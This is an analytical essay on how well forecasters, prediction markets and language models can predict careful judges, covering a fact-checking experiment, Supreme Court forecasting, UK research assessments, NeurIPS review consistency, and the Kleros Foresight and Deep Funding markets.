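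The main group probably predicted the judge better than the other group did. It scored higher on all eight claims, and if the groups were equally good and the claims independent, the probability of one group winning all eight would be only 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%. In the organizers' plot of average scores over time, the groups' 95% confidence intervals overlapped for 80% to 90% of the period. That overlap is weak evidence against a difference, because some claims were harder for everyone, which widens both intervals even though the groups forecast the same claims. The comparison can't show how much of the main group's advantage came from general forecasting skill and how much from effort, familiarity with the software or knowing who the judge was.

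Another reader suggested that the main group might share some of Van Nostrand's biases, since she and the forecasters came from similar communities. If both tended to reject conventional wisdom on certain topics, for instance, the forecasters would predict her well even where she was wrong. The reader guessed that this accounted for a fairly small part of the result. The experiment could not measure this effect, because her verdict was the only standard of accuracy.

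The organizers also doubled the main group's payments after seeing the results, because their scoring scheme had turned out to be too harsh. The increase came too late to affect the forecasts, and it doesn't change the cost estimate, which was based on the value of people's time. But anyone repeating the experiment would probably need to promise larger prizes than the original ones.

Eight of the ten claims were judged, an audit rate of 80%. With that chance of being scored on each claim, a forecaster has nearly the same incentives as in an ordinary tournament. The experiment tested whether people can predict a careful researcher's conclusions, but not whether they would work as hard with a 1% audit rate.

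Van Nostrand's own consistency was harder to test. She drew two of the eight claims at random and spent three more hours on each. For the others, she waited a week, reread her notes and gave new distributions. The organizers concluded that she was highly consistent, but her own account, *Epistemic Spot Check* (2019), gives reasons for doubt. The two claims she drew gained least from extra time, since they were strict factual questions with limited material to read. On several others she had stopped after an hour while still very uncertain, because narrowing the range would have taken much longer. Rereading her notes mainly tested whether she would turn the same evidence into the same numbers, so nobody learned whether more evidence would have changed her verdicts on the difficult claims.

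### Replacing one generalist with several

A reader commenting on the results asked how long the forecasters had spent on each claim. The organizers estimated 30 minutes on average, usually between 10 and 70. The reader pointed out that quite a few forecasters must have spent longer on a claim than Van Nostrand did. If all 19 had spent half an hour on a claim, they would have worked nine and a half hours to predict a judgment that took her 45 minutes. But the estimated cost of the forecasts was 120% of the cost of her evaluation, equivalent to only 54 minutes of her time, so either many forecasters skipped many claims or the organizers valued their hours at far less than hers.

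One of the organizers replied that the number of minutes matters less than what else people could have done with them. The organizer also thought it important that others could do Van Nostrand's work in parallel, even if it took them somewhat longer. The reader wasn't sure that the forecasters were any easier to replace than she was. If they were also generalist researchers, having a group of them spend the same time on the same research was not obviously a way to scale it up. The organizer answered that the selection had been loose, and that some forecasters were very able but others had much less experience.

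The early forecasts supplied most of the benefit, and the first usually came from one of the best forecasters rather than someone less experienced, which weakens that reply. The results fit the reader's worry fairly well, since a few capable researchers may have done most of the useful work. The method could still help an organization that has money and access to capable people but only one judge whom everybody trusts. It would not help much if the organization lacks capable researchers.

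### A later contest

Ought, the research organization that had helped collect the slow-judgment data, ran a similar but smaller contest in July 2020. The judge was Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and the only question was when a majority of researchers working on artificial general intelligence would agree with safety concerns. Shah published his probability distribution over dates. Ought then invited people to post comments that might change his mind, and to predict what his distribution would be after he had read them all. Shah was certain to give a verdict, so there was no random draw.

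Shah changed his mind only a little. He raised the probability that a majority already agreed from 0.1% to 3%, and the probability that it would happen after 2100 or never from 35% to 40%. The winner, Ethan Perez, stayed close to the shape of Shah's original distribution and lowered the probability for dates after 2100 less than the other entrants did. Another entrant described starting from Shah's distribution, assuming that he wouldn't move far, and adjusting for the number of comments and upvotes each argument had received. This is a sensible way to predict a person's conclusion, and it requires hardly any opinion about AI researchers.

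Predicting no change from Van Nostrand's first estimate would have scored about −4. Shah had presumably thought about his question for much longer than three minutes, and predicting almost no change in his view won the prize. How impressive a forecast is depends heavily on what the judge has already said, and a single question can't show whether forecasters reliably do better than predictions based only on those earlier statements.

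### The questions that matter most

The organizers worried that the questions easiest to hand to forecasters might be the ones that matter least. They gave the example of a venture capitalist who asks a crowd to predict which startups he will fund. The crowd predicts "no investment" every time and is right 99 times out of 100. But the one company he would have funded earns more than all the others put together, so the crowd has missed nearly all the value.

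Random audits would probably not reveal the problem. If the investor studied ten of the 100 startups at random, there would be a 90% chance of missing the important one, and in that case the crowd would appear to have a perfect record. Giving more weight to important cases helps only if someone can recognize them in advance.

Probabilities are more useful here than yes-or-no predictions. Suppose the crowd gives the best startup a 10% chance of investment and the others 1% each. It still expects a "no" in every case, but an investor who looks closely at the few startups with the highest forecasts will find the best one. The organizers had a similar use in mind for fact-checking, where forecasters would handle the easy claims and pick out the difficult ones for senior researchers. For this, the crowd has to rank the unusual cases above the ordinary ones, which a good average score doesn't guarantee.

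Some important questions may be impossible to outsource as forecasts. In discussing the results, one of the organizers listed several obstacles, including a need for deep knowledge of the field, reliance on intuitions that are hard to communicate, and long exchanges to work out what the person asking wants to know. A distribution of numbers also can't answer the open-ended questions the reports mention, such as what new ideas could reliably improve the long-term future.

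The experiment offers little evidence either way. The organizers found no correlation between how difficult a claim was to forecast and how important Van Nostrand had rated it. But with only eight claims, a correlation would have to be about 0.7 or stronger to be distinguishable from chance. She had also already turned every claim into a question with a numerical answer, so the forecasters never saw any important part of the book's argument that she couldn't express that way.

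## How well can people predict courts and review panels?

Courts and review panels let us test whether outsiders can predict what careful judges will conclude, with much larger samples than the eight claims Van Nostrand judged. The US Supreme Court decides dozens of cases a year and publishes every ruling, and research assessments and scientific conferences judge hundreds of submissions at a time.

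### Six facts against 83 lawyers

*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) used both a statistical model and a group of legal specialists to predict whether the Court would reverse or affirm the lower court's ruling in every case argued in the term that began in October 2002. Cases usually reach the Court because the losing side, the petitioner, wants that ruling overturned.

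*Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004), a shorter account by the same team, describes the model. The team took the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided and recorded six facts about each: which appeals court it came from, the area of law, the type of petitioner, the type of opponent, whether the lower ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional. From these they built a decision tree for each justice, plus two to pick out likely unanimous cases.

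The tree for Sandra Day O'Connor started with the lower court's ruling and predicted that she would vote to reverse if that ruling was liberal. In 2003 the Court ruled on affirmative action in law school and undergraduate admissions at the same university. The six facts the model used were the same in both cases, so it predicted that she would vote to reverse both rulings. She voted to reverse only in the undergraduate case.

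The specialists were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. They predicted the outcomes of cases in their own fields, without conferring, before the Court heard oral argument.

The model got 51 of 68 cases right, or 75%. The specialists' individual predictions were right 59% of the time. Their majority view was right 66% of the time, excluding seven cases where two specialists disagreed. The team also counted those seven in two other ways, and the model's lead over the majority view wasn't statistically significant under either.

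The specialists predicted individual justices' votes slightly better than the model did (67.9% against 66.7%). They predicted case outcomes less accurately than the model, largely because they were worst at predicting O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote. Feldman (2026), who writes about Supreme Court statistics, points out that a forecaster can get most of the votes in a case right and still get the outcome wrong if the errors include pivotal justices.

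None of the six facts concerns the strength of the legal arguments, so a forecaster can evidently predict a judge's verdicts well without working out which side has the better case. In other fields, simple linear formulas have even outperformed the people whose judgments they copy. But the specialists clearly beat the model on narrow questions of court procedure. In one such case, all three specialists correctly predicted a unanimous vote to affirm, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal.

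### Does a larger crowd do better?

FantasySCOTUS is an online league where anyone can predict Supreme Court justices' votes for points and, in some years, cash prizes. In *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (2017), Katz, Bommarito and Blackman analyzed 636,859 of these predictions, made by 7,284 people on 425 cases over six terms.

They compared the crowd with a rule that requires no knowledge of the case: always guess "reverse." The justices choose which cases to hear, and they tend to choose ones they think the lower court got wrong. The rule was right in 64.6% of the cases, and in about 63% over the Court's previous 35 terms. If the 2002 term was typical, the rule would have beaten the average specialist in the earlier contest.

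A simple majority of everyone who predicted a case was right 66.4% of the time, hardly better than the rule. Following whoever had the best record so far did slightly worse, at 65.7%, probably because some leaders had been lucky on one or two cases. Considering only people who had predicted at least five cases raised the figure to 72.8%.

The study's best result, 80.8% correct, came from a formula that combined the predictions of the 22 highest-ranked people who had predicted at least five cases, with more weight on those at the top. Each prediction used only the records available at the time, but Katz and colleagues chose this formula afterwards as the best of 277,201. On average, the formulas beat the rule by 9.5 percentage points and were right about 74% of the time, which is a fairer estimate of what an organizer could achieve by choosing a formula in advance.

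Most of the improvement came from picking people with good records. That is harder for an organizer who audits few cases, because only audited cases add to a forecaster's record. If Samantha audits 10% of papers, a forecaster has to predict about 50 papers to have five of them scored, and about 500 if she audits 1%.

### Language models and leaked answers

The same three researchers had already built an algorithm, described in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016), that predicted 70.2% of cases correctly across nearly two centuries of decisions. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a language model, Llama 3.1, on material from the 2010 to 2023 terms, including lower court rulings, briefs and oral argument transcripts. He tested it on the term that began in October 2024 and ran versions of the older methods on the same term for comparison.

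| Method, 2024 term | Votes correct | Cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Ruger and colleagues' six-fact model, retrained | 68% | 72% |
| Katz and colleagues' algorithm, using only what was known at oral argument | 68% | 73% |
| Stiglitz's language model | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% |

The language model got 46 of 56 cases right, five more than the rule and three or four more than the crowd. With so few cases, the standard error is about five percentage points, so the model's lead over the crowd could easily be luck. The crowd predicted votes much better than the model did, but its members could read commentary and wait until just before the decision, while the model had to predict at the end of oral argument. The model identified only seven of the 15 cases in which the Court affirmed.

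The model's Brier score for votes was 0.17. Stiglitz compares this with 0.35 for someone who always predicts "reverse" with certainty. But a forecaster with no knowledge of the cases could have scored 0.23 by giving every vote a 65% chance of being a vote to reverse, and the model's advantage over that forecaster is much smaller.

When researchers test a language model on past cases, its training data may already contain the answers. Llama 3.1 came out before the 2024 term began, so it can't have learned those rulings in its original training. But Stiglitz used other leading language models to extract information from the briefs and transcripts. If any of those models had trained on the rulings, their summaries could contain hints of the outcomes.

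The description of a case can also reveal the result if it comes from the published judgment, which the judge writes after deciding. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) tested this on UK Employment Tribunal decisions. A model given only the revealing cues, 4% of the features, did nearly as well as models given the full text. When the researchers removed those cues from the training data, accuracy hardly fell, so models can also learn from legitimate information. But a high score on the unedited text doesn't show how well a model would have predicted the result before the judgment.

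*Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) found no sign that models were more accurate on court decisions they could have seen in training, though the comparison can't rule out memorization. Only two of the models had published training cutoffs early enough to guarantee that every 2025 decision was new to them. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) similarly compares 1,942 forecasting questions whose answers the models could have learned in training with 827 whose answers came too late to be included. Using only recent cases reduces the risk of memorization but leaves small samples. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), for example, uses 30 cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

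Collecting forecasts before the court rules is the surest way to keep knowledge of the outcome from influencing them. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* (2025) did this by inviting the public to compete with language models on pending cases. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the same term. They concluded that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy on votes came from the justices' usual ideological alignment. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, particularly in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds. Newer models may do better, but their accuracy would still need to be compared with what can be predicted just from knowing which justices usually vote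 together.

### A market in research ratings

A choice between "reverse" and "affirm" is much coarser than Samantha's scores. The UK's 2014 Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment of university research, is a closer match. Experts graded each department's work from one to four stars, and a weighted average of the grades gives a score out of 4.

In *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations*, Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) ran a market on the scores of 33 chemistry departments shortly before the results came out. They invited researchers and PhD students from UK chemistry departments, and 16 took part. Participants first predicted each department's score in a survey and said how well they knew the department. They then had two weeks to trade, each with points worth £30. A contract paid out if a department's score fell in a particular range, such as 3.00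 to 3.25. Participants could always trade with a computer program, which started every range at the same price.

| Forecast | Correlation with scores | Correlation with rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Survey, simple average | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Survey, weighted by knowledge of the department | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Scores from the previous assessment, in 2008 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The market did no better overall than asking people, and neither did better than looking up the previous verdict. With only 33 departments, most of these differences could be due to chance.

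The market's predicted scores were closer to the actual ones on average than the survey's, because the survey answers were too spread out. But part of this advantage came from the starting prices. More than half of the departments attracted four or fewer traders, and Heriot-Watt and Queen's Belfast attracted none. The market's forecast for both was 2.75, the average implied by equal starting prices, and they scored 3.01 and 2.93.

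The market made one of its largest errors on Liverpool, predicting a score of 2.85 when the assessors gave it 3.50, the second-highest score. Departments could choose which staff to submit, and Munafo and colleagues found that those submitting a smaller share of their eligible staff tended to do better than the survey had predicted, with a correlation of −0.68. They found no clear pattern like this for the market. The survey participants may have been rating whole departments, while the assessors saw only the work that each department selected, which suggests that forecasters need to know what material the judge will see.

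### The ceiling on predictability

Even the best possible forecaster will miss some verdicts if the judging is noisy, because two equally careful panels can reach different conclusions about the same paper, and a single forecast can't match both.

In 2014, the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its 1,678 submissions to two separate committees to measure how often they would disagree. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. Cortes and Lawrence chaired the program that year. Cortes had predicted 25% and Lawrence 20%, while the median forecast on a public forecasting site was about 30%.

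Because the conference rejects most submissions, the disagreement strongly affected which papers got in. One committee accepted 43 papers, and the other accepted only 22 of those. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that committees choosing at random would have disagreed on 37.5% of the papers. When NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, the committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers, so consistency had changed little.

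The two committees' average scores for the same papers had a correlation of 0.55. This is the reliability of the scores, and it limits how well anyone can predict them. Suppose a committee's verdict V is T + E, where T is the average verdict that all equally qualified committees would give the paper, and E is an error peculiar to one committee that nobody can foresee. Two committees share T but have independent errors, so the correlation between their verdicts is

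reliability = (variance of T) / (variance of V)

The best possible forecast is T. Its covariance with V is just the variance of T, so its correlation with V is the standard deviation of T divided by the standard deviation of V:

highest possible correlation = √reliability

For the NeurIPS committees, the estimated ceiling is √0.55, or about 0.74. The standard error of the 0.55 is 0.065, so the true ceiling could easily be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.78.

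A perfect forecaster would therefore predict a committee's scores better than a second committee could, since the second committee makes its own errors. A correlation of 0.6 between a forecaster's predictions and the verdicts is also better than it looks. Dividing by the ceiling gives a correlation with T of 0.6/0.74, or 0.81, and the organizer would rather know T than the verdicts.

Noisy verdicts also limit how much forecasts can improve an estimated average. At a reliability of 0.55, even perfect forecasts cut the standard error by only a third.

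Averaging the scores of several panels raises the ceiling on how accurately anyone can predict the result. The average of two NeurIPS committees would have a reliability of (2 × 0.55)/(1 + 0.55), or 0.71, and a ceiling of 0.84. Hanson's plan to have several groups of historians rank each paper should also help, though it requires several times as much judging. Deep Funding has a similar problem because its jurors disagree.

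The chemistry forecasters probably had more room to improve. The 2008 and 2014 assessments correlated at 0.84, although six years had passed and the departments had presumably changed. If the two assessments were equally reliable, their reliability was at least 0.84 and the ceiling at least 0.92.

High reliability doesn't make verdicts correct. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers based on their number of references. The committees would agree perfectly, and a forecaster who counted references would have a perfect record. At the real conference, accepted papers' scores had almost no correlation with their citations seven years later (0.05). Among rejected papers, higher scores went with more citations. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but this suggests that the reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at telling good ones apart. A perfect forecast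 of the reviewers' scores would have had the same weakness.

### Predicting one person

A single named expert may be easier to predict than a committee of strangers. Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into the paper's quality as reviewers in general see it, the reviewer's leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they adjusted for leniency, shared quality and personal opinion each accounted for about half of the variation.

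If forecasters don't know who will review a paper, they can't predict the personal half of a score. If Samantha reviews every paper, some of that half may reflect stable preferences, such as a dislike of long theoretical introductions, which forecasters can learn from her earlier verdicts. How accurately they can predict her scores is limited by how consistently she would score the same paper twice, not by how well she agrees with colleagues. The NeurIPS data don't measure that consistency, because nobody reviewed the same paper twice from scratch.

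Some judges are also more predictable than others. Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 67% of Samuel Alito's votes, but 86% of Sonia Sotomayor's and 86% of Ketanji Brown Jackson's. With about 56 votes per justice, only the largest of these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Sotomayor thinks AI forecasts show that "we're way too predictable" (Washington Examiner, *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings*).

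Supreme Court forecasters have far more to learn from than Samantha's forecasters would. Stiglitz had about 1,000 decisions and 9,000 individual votes, while Van Nostrand's forecasters had two short pilot rounds. The justices also question both sides in public before they decide, which gives forecasters hints that an expert working alone does not. When Stiglitz removed the oral arguments from the model's data, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for Jackson and Sotomayor, but hardly at all for Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett.

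The Supreme Court's record can't show whether people who learn to predict a judge also learn what is true. As Stiglitz notes, the Court to some extent makes law when it decides a case, so there is often no independent answer to compare with its ruling. But Samantha can give a high score to a paper whose main result is false. To test whether her forecasters would notice, we need cases where someone later finds out the truth.

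## What happened when traders bet on a judge's verdict?

Courts and review panels give verdicts whether or not anyone forecasts them. In the last few years, people who work on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, have set up markets on verdicts that judges gave only because the organizers asked for them.

They got the idea from Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, who calls it distilled human judgement in *From prediction markets to info finance* (2024) and credits Hanson with the basic proposal. For each decision, a community opens a small, subsidized market on what its trusted but expensive process would conclude. It acts on the market price in most cases and runs the process in perhaps 0.01% of all cases. The community could pick the cases for the full process at random, by how much trading they attract, or by some of each.

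Buterin had described a simpler version earlier, in *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs*. Votes on a post would be bets on how a moderator, "a guy named Doug", would rule on it. If 40 units of currency backed the post and 30 opposed it, each supporter would risk only three quarters of their stake, so that each side had 30 units at risk. Software could hide posts that had more money bet against them than for them. This resembles Christiano's moderation scheme, but in Buterin's version an attacker with 100 fake accounts has no more influence than one person with the same amount of money.

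Buterin's options for settling the unchecked markets include canceling the trades, paying everybody nothing, or rounding the average price to 0 or 1 and treating that as the verdict. Rounding would work badly when checks are rare. Suppose "yes" costs 20 cents and a trader is certain that the trusted process would return "yes". Unless the trader can lift the average price above 50 cents, a "yes" contract pays $1 only if the market is checked, which happens one time in 10,000. The trader would make more by betting on "no" with everyone else. Canceling the trades avoids this problem, but then an insight worth $20 in a market that was certain to be checked is worth a fifth of a cent.

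Buterin expects AI traders to make such small sums worthwhile. Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes him saying that they could draw fairly good information out of markets with only $10 of trading. This helps with the cost of the forecaster's time but not with rounding, since an AI trading for profit would also bet with the crowd.

People can also use forecasts to choose which cases to look at first. *Distilled Human Judgment*, a post by the head of the Ethereum Foundation's work on AI and public goods, proposes using models to predict which social media posts will receive a community note, a correction added by other users. Reviewers would start with the posts most likely to get one, which might cut the wait for a note from five hours to 30 minutes. After two days, anyone can see which posts received notes, so scoring the forecasts requires no special audit.

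### Sixteen films and one judge

Kleros, an organization that runs online arbitration with randomly selected jurors, tried the idea in spring 2026 in an experiment called Foresight. The judge was its co-founder Clément Lesaege, who also helped design Deep Funding. Traders predicted the percentile score he would give each of 16 films if he watched it, according to Kleros' *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market*. A score of 65 means he likes the film more than 65% of those he has rated on Criticker, a public film-rating site. At that score, an "up" token for the film would pay 65 cents and a "down" token 35 cents.

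Lesaege would watch only five of the films: the three with the highest prices when trading closed, one drawn at random from the other 13, and one he chose himself. Trades on the remaining 11 would bring neither profit nor loss.

The experiment could test only how well traders predict a judge, because Lesaege's taste in films, like many Supreme Court rulings, can't be checked against an independent answer.

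The market ran from March 5 to April 3, with 113 traders. Many used free credit from Kleros, which gave $25 to attendees of an Ethereum conference and to people on a register of verified humans, and $50 to a smaller group whom Lesaege picked. Kleros published the results in *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste*. The last column and its mean are added here for comparison.

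| Film | Lesaege's score | Market | Criticker | Lesaege's ChatGPT | ChatGPT without memory | Always 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *12 Angry Men* (top three) | 27 | 71 | 79 | 30 | 90 | 50 |
| *Alien* (top three) | 23 | 70 | 86 | 55 | 88 | 50 |
| *Bacurau* (top three) | 30 | 67 | 62 | 55 | 83 | 50 |
| *Judge Dredd* (random) | 37 | 54 | 24 | 57 | 45 | 50 |
| *Demolition Man* (his choice) | 76 | 61 | 46 | 61 | 69 | 50 |
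| **Mean error** | | 32 | 38 | 19 | 39 | 21.8 |

(Kleros gives about 42 for ChatGPT without memory, which it ran three times. The predictions in the table come to 39.)

### Did the traders know anything about his taste?

The market's average error was 32 points, compared with 38 for Criticker's general ratings. Kleros calls this "a real signal, not noise", but the numbers don't support that. Someone who had never heard of Lesaege or the films could have guessed 50 every time and been off by 21.8 points on average, about ten points less than the market. They could have chosen 50 in advance, because percentile scores average 50 by construction. For a film drawn at random from those Lesaege has rated, a guess of 50 has an expected error of 25 points.

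The market's lead over Criticker is also weak evidence. The market was closer on three films and Criticker on two, and by chance alone the market would be closer on at least three of five films half the time. The market's prices were mostly less extreme than Criticker's ratings, which helps whenever a forecaster knows little. Moving each Criticker rating halfway toward 50 lowers its mean error from 38 to 27, which is better than the market's, and this adjustment requires no knowledge of Lesaege.

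Ranking the films was no more successful. Kleros reports the same average ranking error, 2.4 places, for the market, Criticker and ChatGPT without memory. With five films, 2.4 is the worst possible score, and a random order would average 1.6. But a random order would score 2.4 one time in six, so this result doesn't show that the traders expected the reverse of his taste.

Of the predictors Kleros tested, only Lesaege's own ChatGPT account, which had a memory of his preferences and past ratings, beat a constant guess of 50. Its mean error was 19 and its ranking error was 0.6. Its lead of under three points over the constant guess is tiny for five films, though the ranking is more impressive. Kleros says the result was unsurprising because the account had direct access to his taste. But Lesaege had shared his Criticker profile before the experiment so that people could study his past scores.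 The traders therefore had much of the same information, and apparently made little use of it.

Four of the five prices were too high, by between 17 and 47 points. Lesaege suggests that he is more likely to remember, and so to rate, films he liked, so a film he finds ordinary falls in the lower half of his rated films. He also says that he normally watches films he expects to enjoy, whereas traders picked most of these. Both effects are plausible, but the rules had explained what the percentiles meant, and a careful trader could have allowed for this. The three worst overestimates were also the three films that Lesaege watched because their prices were high, and choosing films this way tends to select overestimates.

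The rules may also have discouraged traders from correcting the prices. Someone who thought that *Alien* deserved 23 instead of 70 could buy a down token for about 30 cents and collect 77. But if the trade pushed *Alien* out of the top three, Lesaege would probably not watch it, and the trade would earn nothing. The fourth film closed between 61 and 67, so a trader could safely lower the price of *Alien* by only a few points. By contrast, a trader who pushed an underpriced film into the top three ensured that it would count. Most traders probably didn't think this far ahead with $25 of free credit at stake.

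*Judge Dredd* was the only film drawn at random, so it is the only reliable evidence about the films Lesaege didn't choose and the market didn't favor. The market missed its score by 17 points, but one film isn't enough to judge how far to trust the prices of the 11 he never watched.

For a second round, Kleros had Lesaege pick the candidate films himself. He will probably like those more, which should bring his scores closer to the prices. But smaller errors wouldn't show that traders had learned his taste, because anyone can guess that he will enjoy the films he picks. To show that, the market would have to beat a constant guess equal to his average score for films he picks. Kleros also plans to have traders predict professional appraisals of houses, with appraisers visiting only some of the houses.

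### Dividing the credit for Ethereum

Deep Funding uses the same idea to divide money among open-source software projects. Ethereum depends on thousands of them, and many of their developers work for little or no pay. Existing ways of distributing donations tend to reward popularity. Yeung and colleagues complain that one program gave an analytics dashboard the same amount as Protocol Guild, which represents all the core software that runs the network.

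The scheme gives each project a share, or weight, of the credit for Ethereum, and the weights add up to 1. Each project also gets an originality score, which is the fraction of its credit that it keeps. The rest goes to the software it was built from, again in shares that add up to 1. The Brave web browser, for example, might score only 0.2, because it is a modified version of another browser. If a project has a weight of 0.1 and an originality score of 0.8, it receives $35,000 from a $350,000 fund, keeps $28,000 and passes on $7,000.

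Nobody can say offhand whether a project deserves 1.4% or 1.9% of the credit for Ethereum, so jurors compare two projects at a time. They choose the more valuable one and say how many times more valuable it is. The organizers then look for the set of weights that fits all the answers best. A contestant named Umer Farooq explains the method in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*. Each project i gets a score sᵢ, and a juror's statement that project i is r times as valuable as project j becomes

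sᵢ − sⱼ = log r + error

The organizers choose scores that keep the overall error small. The weight of project i is then exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all projects.

For example, suppose jurors say that A is 4 times as valuable as B, that B is twice as valuable as C, and that A is 4 times as valuable as C. The first two answers imply that A is worth 8 times as much as C, so the three can't all be right. The best fit spreads the inconsistency evenly and makes A 3.2 times as valuable as B, B 1.6 times as valuable as C, and A 5 times as valuable as C. The resulting weights for A, B and C are 66%, 21% and 13%.

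The fit uses the Huber loss to limit the effect of extreme answers. This loss grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. Extreme answers can still have a large effect. Allan Niemerg's *Lessons from Building Verdict* describes a juror who rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs. After the organizers combined this rating with all the other answers, Solidity received about a quarter of the funding. The juror may not have intended that, and the software gave no way to find out.

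### How well the jurors agreed

Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors made 611 comparisons. Thirty jurors compared Ethereum's main building blocks, which are all fairly important, and 21 compared the software underneath, which ranges from critical libraries to minor utilities. Two jurors choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. When exactly two jurors had judged the same pair, they chose the same project 63% of the time for the main building blocks and 89% of the time for the underlying software.

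These percentages come from only 60 and 28 pairs, so each has a standard error of about six points. They also imply a limit on how well anyone could predict a single juror's choice. If a share p of all potential jurors prefers the same project, two jurors drawn at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 63% when p is about 75%. A forecaster who always knew the majority's choice would still mispredict a quarter of the individual votes on the main projects, or more if opinion is more evenly divided on some pairs than on others. For the varied projects, the same calculation gives a maximum accuracy of 94%.

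Judging from the gaps between their votes, jurors spent a median of 2.8 minutes on a pair of main projects and 1.3 minutes on other pairs, including the time they spent typing their reasons. During the design, people had argued for anything from five seconds to ten minutes. On the main projects, jurors who took longer didn't give noticeably larger or smaller ratios. More time may be useless, or a few extra minutes may not be enough to learn anything new about a large piece of software. Deep Funding relies on many quick opinions, unlike Gooen's scheme, which relies on a few very thorough ones.

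Niemerg analyzed a slightly larger set of about 650 comparisons and found that 40% of the time, jurors disagreed about which project was more valuable. The median ratio they stated was 5, but the weights that best fitted all their answers implied a median ratio of only 1.8. Niemerg concluded that jurors exaggerated differences roughly threefold.

Part of that gap may come from disagreement rather than exaggeration, because a consensus is usually milder than the opinions that go into it. Suppose every juror sincerely thinks one project in each pair is 5 times as valuable as the other, but any two jurors disagree 40% of the time about which one. On a typical pair, the jurors would split about 72 to 28. Averaging the logarithms of their answers and converting back gives a ratio of 5^(0.72 − 0.28), or about 2. The Huber loss gives more weight to the majority, so the ratio could be higher. Some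 jurors surely did exaggerate, since they had no reference point for what a large ratio looks like.

### From a contest to a market

Deep Funding began as a data science contest. Entrants submitted weights for every project, the organizers compared these with the jury's answers, and the best models won prizes and determined the funding. Yeung and colleagues give several reasons for adding a market. A contestant can enter many models under different names and collect a prize for whichever happens to be accurate, but a trader who tried this would have to put money behind every entry, and bets in opposite directions would largely cancel out. Traders can also bet on the few projects they know about instead of submitting a weight for all of them.

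Here too, a trader pays $1 for a full set of tokens, one for each project, but each token pays out the share of that dollar that the jury's comparisons give its project. The token for a project with a final weight of 4% pays out four cents. This part of the design needs no random draw, because the comparisons give every project a weight.

The organizers ran both versions side by side on 45 projects in late 2025. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a report by the organizers, says the contest drew 30 entries and traders put more than $10,000 into the market. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three a small loss. The report calls this good news for a system that rewards accuracy.

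Half the subsidized traders made money, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because some traders profit in any market. The organizers' loss is more informative. They put about $44,000 into an automated trading program so that traders could always trade, and got about $38,000 back. Traders as a group can take money from such a program only if, on balance, they buy tokens that turn out to be worth more than they paid. If the missing $6,000 went to traders, the trading probably moved prices from their starting points toward the jury's weights. The loss doesn't show how far prices moved or how close they came to those weights.

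The report treats the $6,000 as the price of information, which assumes that the final prices were more accurate than the starting ones. Comparing both sets of prices with the jury's weights would be an easy and direct check, and more informative than any count of winning traders.

### Does hiding the jurors make traders aim at the truth?

A market that pays according to a jury's opinion should predict that opinion, including its mistakes. Let w be the share of credit that a project truly deserves, which nobody can measure, and let b be the jury's expected bias. The jury will on average award w + b, so a perfectly informed trader will trade until the price is w + b. Yeung and colleagues argue that if the organizers select the jurors after trading ends, or keep their names secret, traders can't know the bias and will trade until the price is w.

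The argument works for jurors' personal biases. If traders learn that a juror wrote one of the competing projects, they will expect a generous verdict and bid up that project's price. If they don't know who will serve, they can only predict what a typical juror would say. They also have less reason to study individual jurors' quirks, so the price may be less erratic than the verdict of the few who serve.

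But traders can expect the jurors to be biased even without knowing who they are. The jurors' bias is b = c + d, where c is the average bias of everyone who might serve and d is how far the chosen jurors depart from that average. Keeping the names secret makes the expected value of d zero but doesn't change c, so traders who can estimate c will trade until the price is w + c.

Suppose two projects deserve 60% and 40% of the credit, a ratio of 1.5 to 1, and nearly all jurors state ratios twice as large as the true ones. They will report 3 to 1, which gives weights of 75% and 25%. A trader who knows this makes money by pushing the first project's price up to 75%, no matter who the jurors are.

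Traders have a good chance to learn such habits, because the organizers published hundreds of earlier comparisons for training models. A contestant called i-anasop, also writing in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, first tried to estimate a project's importance from how much other software depends on it. This measure had a slightly negative correlation with the jury's weights (−0.13), although it seems sensible for a scheme meant to reward hidden foundations, and the contestant dropped it. Jurors gave the highest weights to the programs and specifications that define the Ethereum network, which other projects on the list don't build on, and only moderate weights to a cryptographic library that 26 others use.

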